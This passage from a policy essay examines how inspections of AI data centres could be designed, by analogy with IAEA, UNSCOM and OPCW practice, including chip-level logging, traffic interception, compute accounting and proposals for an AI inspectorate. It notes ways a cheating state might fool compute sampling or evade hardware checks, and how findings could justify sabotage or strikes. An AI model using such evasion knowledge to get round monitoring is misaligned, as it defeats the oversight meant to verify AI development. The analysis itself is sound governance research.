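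The United States and China are closer to India and Pakistan's position, and could similarly promise not to attack each other's data centres. Blurring coordinates would do little to protect large data centres that satellites can already find. To make the promise, they would have to reject mutual assured AI malfunction, which relies on each side's threat to sabotage the other's projects. The promise would also have to cover cyberattacks, since nuclear powers are more likely to sabotage each other's data centres than to bomb them. Mehmood recommends a separate ban on cyberattacks for India and Pakistan. But a government can deny sabotage much more easily than an air raid.

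### Rules for reports and votes

Laws against attack leave the finding itself untouched, so a second group of remedies concerns how inspectors and governments produce it.

The IAEA already separates the Secretariat's reports from the Board's votes. But Dolzikova points out that member governments with their own interests fund the Secretariat and that their nationals staff it. She has criticised Grossi for being too outspoken on some questions, which she thinks makes it easier for others to exploit the Agency's work.

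In June 2025 the separation did little to limit Israel's use of the finding, because Foreign Minister Sa'ar cited the Board's vote, which was already political. A stricter rule could stop the Board from ordering a special report by a particular date. Governments could then no longer control when a finding arrived, which would make findings less useful as an occasion for attack. But the Board sometimes has good reason to want an answer quickly, and an attacker can also plan around a regular report whose date is known in advance.

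Inspectors could also state in every report what their findings do not show. Grossi's report of May 2025 did this with its sentence about "no credible indications", but the Board left that sentence out of its resolution. The practice would work better if the Board also had to state, in any finding of non-compliance, what it had not found, such as diversion or a weapons programme. An attacker could still quote only part of the finding, as Clinton shortened Butler's conclusion in 1998, but any diplomat could respond by quoting the rest.

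The inspected state can misuse such a statement too, as Iran's ambassador did when he overstated that sentence in his letter to the Security Council. Inspectors who add a warning for potential attackers have to expect the inspected state to claim that the warning clears it of wrongdoing.

A fixed period for correction would give the inspected state time to respond before a finding had any consequence. The Board's October deadline for Iran in 2003 worked somewhat like this, and left time for a deal. In 2025 Iran had less than a day before Israel attacked. If members had agreed to wait, say, 90 days before acting on any finding, Israel could still have attacked on its own intelligence, but it would have been much harder for it to cite the finding and call the attack a last resort in the same letter.

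Ninety days is also long enough to move uranium or copy an AI model, so the rule would need an exception for emergencies, which an attacker would claim. The end of the period could itself become an occasion for an attack, as the end of Trump's 60-day limit for talks with Iran may have.

Limits on sharing data are the only reporting rules that help keep inspection findings from being used to choose targets. The IAEA's model agreement already sets such limits, and the UN panel that reviewed UNSCOM's work in 1999 wanted fewer inspectors on loan from governments.

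Inspectors can't cut themselves off from foreign governments completely, though. UNSCOM needed them to decode its recordings, and the IAEA's inquiry in Iran drew on documents that Iran says came from Israel. Secrecy also makes a favourable report less persuasive, because a government that suspects its rival may not be reassured by inspectors who cannot show it the evidence.

### Managed access in chemical inspections

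The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that the OPCW enforces, has a procedure called managed access that lets a state keep inspectors from learning sensitive information they could later leak. Any member can ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site in another member state. The inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off its computers and limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists. It may also limit inspectors to some of the buildings, which they pick at random. In exchange, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it withholds is unrelated to chemical weapons.

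Suppose a company is developing a new pesticide and does not want competitors to know the formula. The inspectors' instrument can show that a sample contains no nerve agent without identifying what it does contain.

The procedure protects trade and military secrets well, but it does not protect the building from attack, because the inspectors and the government that requested the inspection have to know where it is. Covering a machine may also increase suspicion, especially if the inspected state's alternative explanation is weak. Even if inspectors find no listed chemicals, the site may still be attacked, as the bombing of Barzah showed.

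### Proving what a data centre did

Managed access suits chemicals because a test can give a yes-or-no answer. Checking what thousands of AI chips have been doing is harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect cheating on its own. The three hardware layers are security features inside the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The proposal covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months.

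The first layer builds on features that some chips already have. Secure boot lets a chip start only if its basic software carries an approved digital signature. Confidential computing keeps data sealed off from the rest of the machine while the chip works on them. Together, these features could let a chip keep a trustworthy log of its work, which could be checked confidentially against what its owner declared. The check would prove that a model came from the declared data and code without revealing any of them to the inspectors.

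This could eventually be the most precise method, but it requires governments to trust whoever made the chip. A Chinese laboratory using an American-designed chip might reasonably wonder what else the chip was recording. In Iraq, American technicians hid antennas in equipment for UNSCOM's own cameras. Baker and colleagues list how to look for hidden flaws in chips as an unsolved research problem, and existing chips found to be insecure may need replacing.

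The second layer avoids some of this by leaving the chips alone. Training a large model requires many chips to exchange data constantly. A device that experts from both sides had examined would copy this traffic from the cables. A small cluster of computers, physically guarded by both sides, would compare the copy with the declared work. If it matched, the inspectors would learn that the chips had done the declared job and nothing else. The copied traffic could reveal a lot about the model, so the whole arrangement depends on the guarded cluster.

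In the third layer, inspectors would account for computing much as the IAEA accounts for uranium. Power meters and other sensors would give an estimate of how much computing a data centre did. Secure chips would rerun samples of the declared work to check that it happened as described, and the inspectors would add up the total. If the sensors implied 100 units of computing and the declared jobs accounted for 97, the inspectors would report that three were unexplained. They wouldn't need to know whether the 97 went to medical research or a chatbot. A cheat might design code and data to fool the sampling, and no one yet has a reliable test for that.

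All three methods could keep training records from thieves and saboteurs, but they would do much less to hide potential bombing targets. Inspectors must also establish that there are no secret data centres, and logs from declared chips provide no evidence about undeclared ones. To rule out secret sites, inspectors need locations, shipping records, satellite pictures and tips from spies, much of which an attacker would also want.

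The methods that are ready soonest are also the ones that expose people. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower schemes and interviews could start with little preparation, but a determined cheat could probably get around the hardware layers until research advances considerably. An early agreement would therefore have to rely on the layers that give governments the least privacy.

None of this can stop a government from citing the result to justify an attack. "Three units unexplained" can be abused in the same way as "not able to verify". Baker and colleagues mention that verifiers could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, and compare this with nuclear practice. Without that presumption, a cheating state could simply refuse to let inspectors in. But the presumption also invites the inference that American officials drew when Saddam closed his palaces to inspectors, which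 he did partly to protect himself.

They do propose one safeguard against hasty punishment. Where verification hardware could also disable chips, several parties would have to approve any action. MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, lets a single state act on evidence it finds credible. But a rule about approving shutdowns would not restrain a government that preferred to attack by air.

### Designs for an AI inspectorate

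Two proposals from 2026 deal with who would do the inspecting. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses. The closest to nuclear safeguards is a hardware inventory. The operator of a data centre would list its chips, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems for a central authority, which would keep the list confidential, as the IAEA does with states' declarations. Krawec rates this as hardly feasible for now, because no existing authority could demand the lists. If such an authority existed, a single leak could give an attacker a country's whole inventory.

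Krawec's most practical suggestion is that independent researchers build a public version, for AI, of the IAEA's database on nuclear activity. That database automatically collects news, scientific papers, trade announcements and social media posts, which analysts then check. The AI version would need nobody's consent, and governments could not respond by expelling inspectors because it would not use any. But it would include shipping information on hardware, labeled with the country and company involved, and anyone looking for targets could search it too.

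In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari would rather create a new body to inspect AI than give the job to the IAEA. They studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time. In treaties with many members, an institution supplied the inspectors in 47 percent of cases. If the United States and China inspected each other, each one's inspectors would report directly to the government most able to attack or sabotage the other. The confidential methods would be most valuable then.

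For a larger treaty, Andersson Sundén and colleagues want an organisation modelled on the OPCW, with a monitoring network like the one that detects nuclear tests. The network would monitor electricity grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services. Inspectors would visit when something looked wrong or a member asked, and would routinely visit the most important sites. An unusual pattern of computing would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. The researchers want the trigger to be automatic because states have tended not to request challenge inspections when the suspect had a powerful protector.

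An automatic trigger would also make it harder for a hostile government to choose when an inspection takes place. But an attacker could cite the alarm itself before inspectors had found out whether it was false. Keeping alarms confidential until someone had checked them would reduce that risk, though it would conflict with the proposal's aim of building trust by sharing information among members.

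Difficulty hiring experts could undo much of the protection. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate that could not match those salaries would be tempted to borrow experts from governments, as UNSCOM did, or from the companies themselves.
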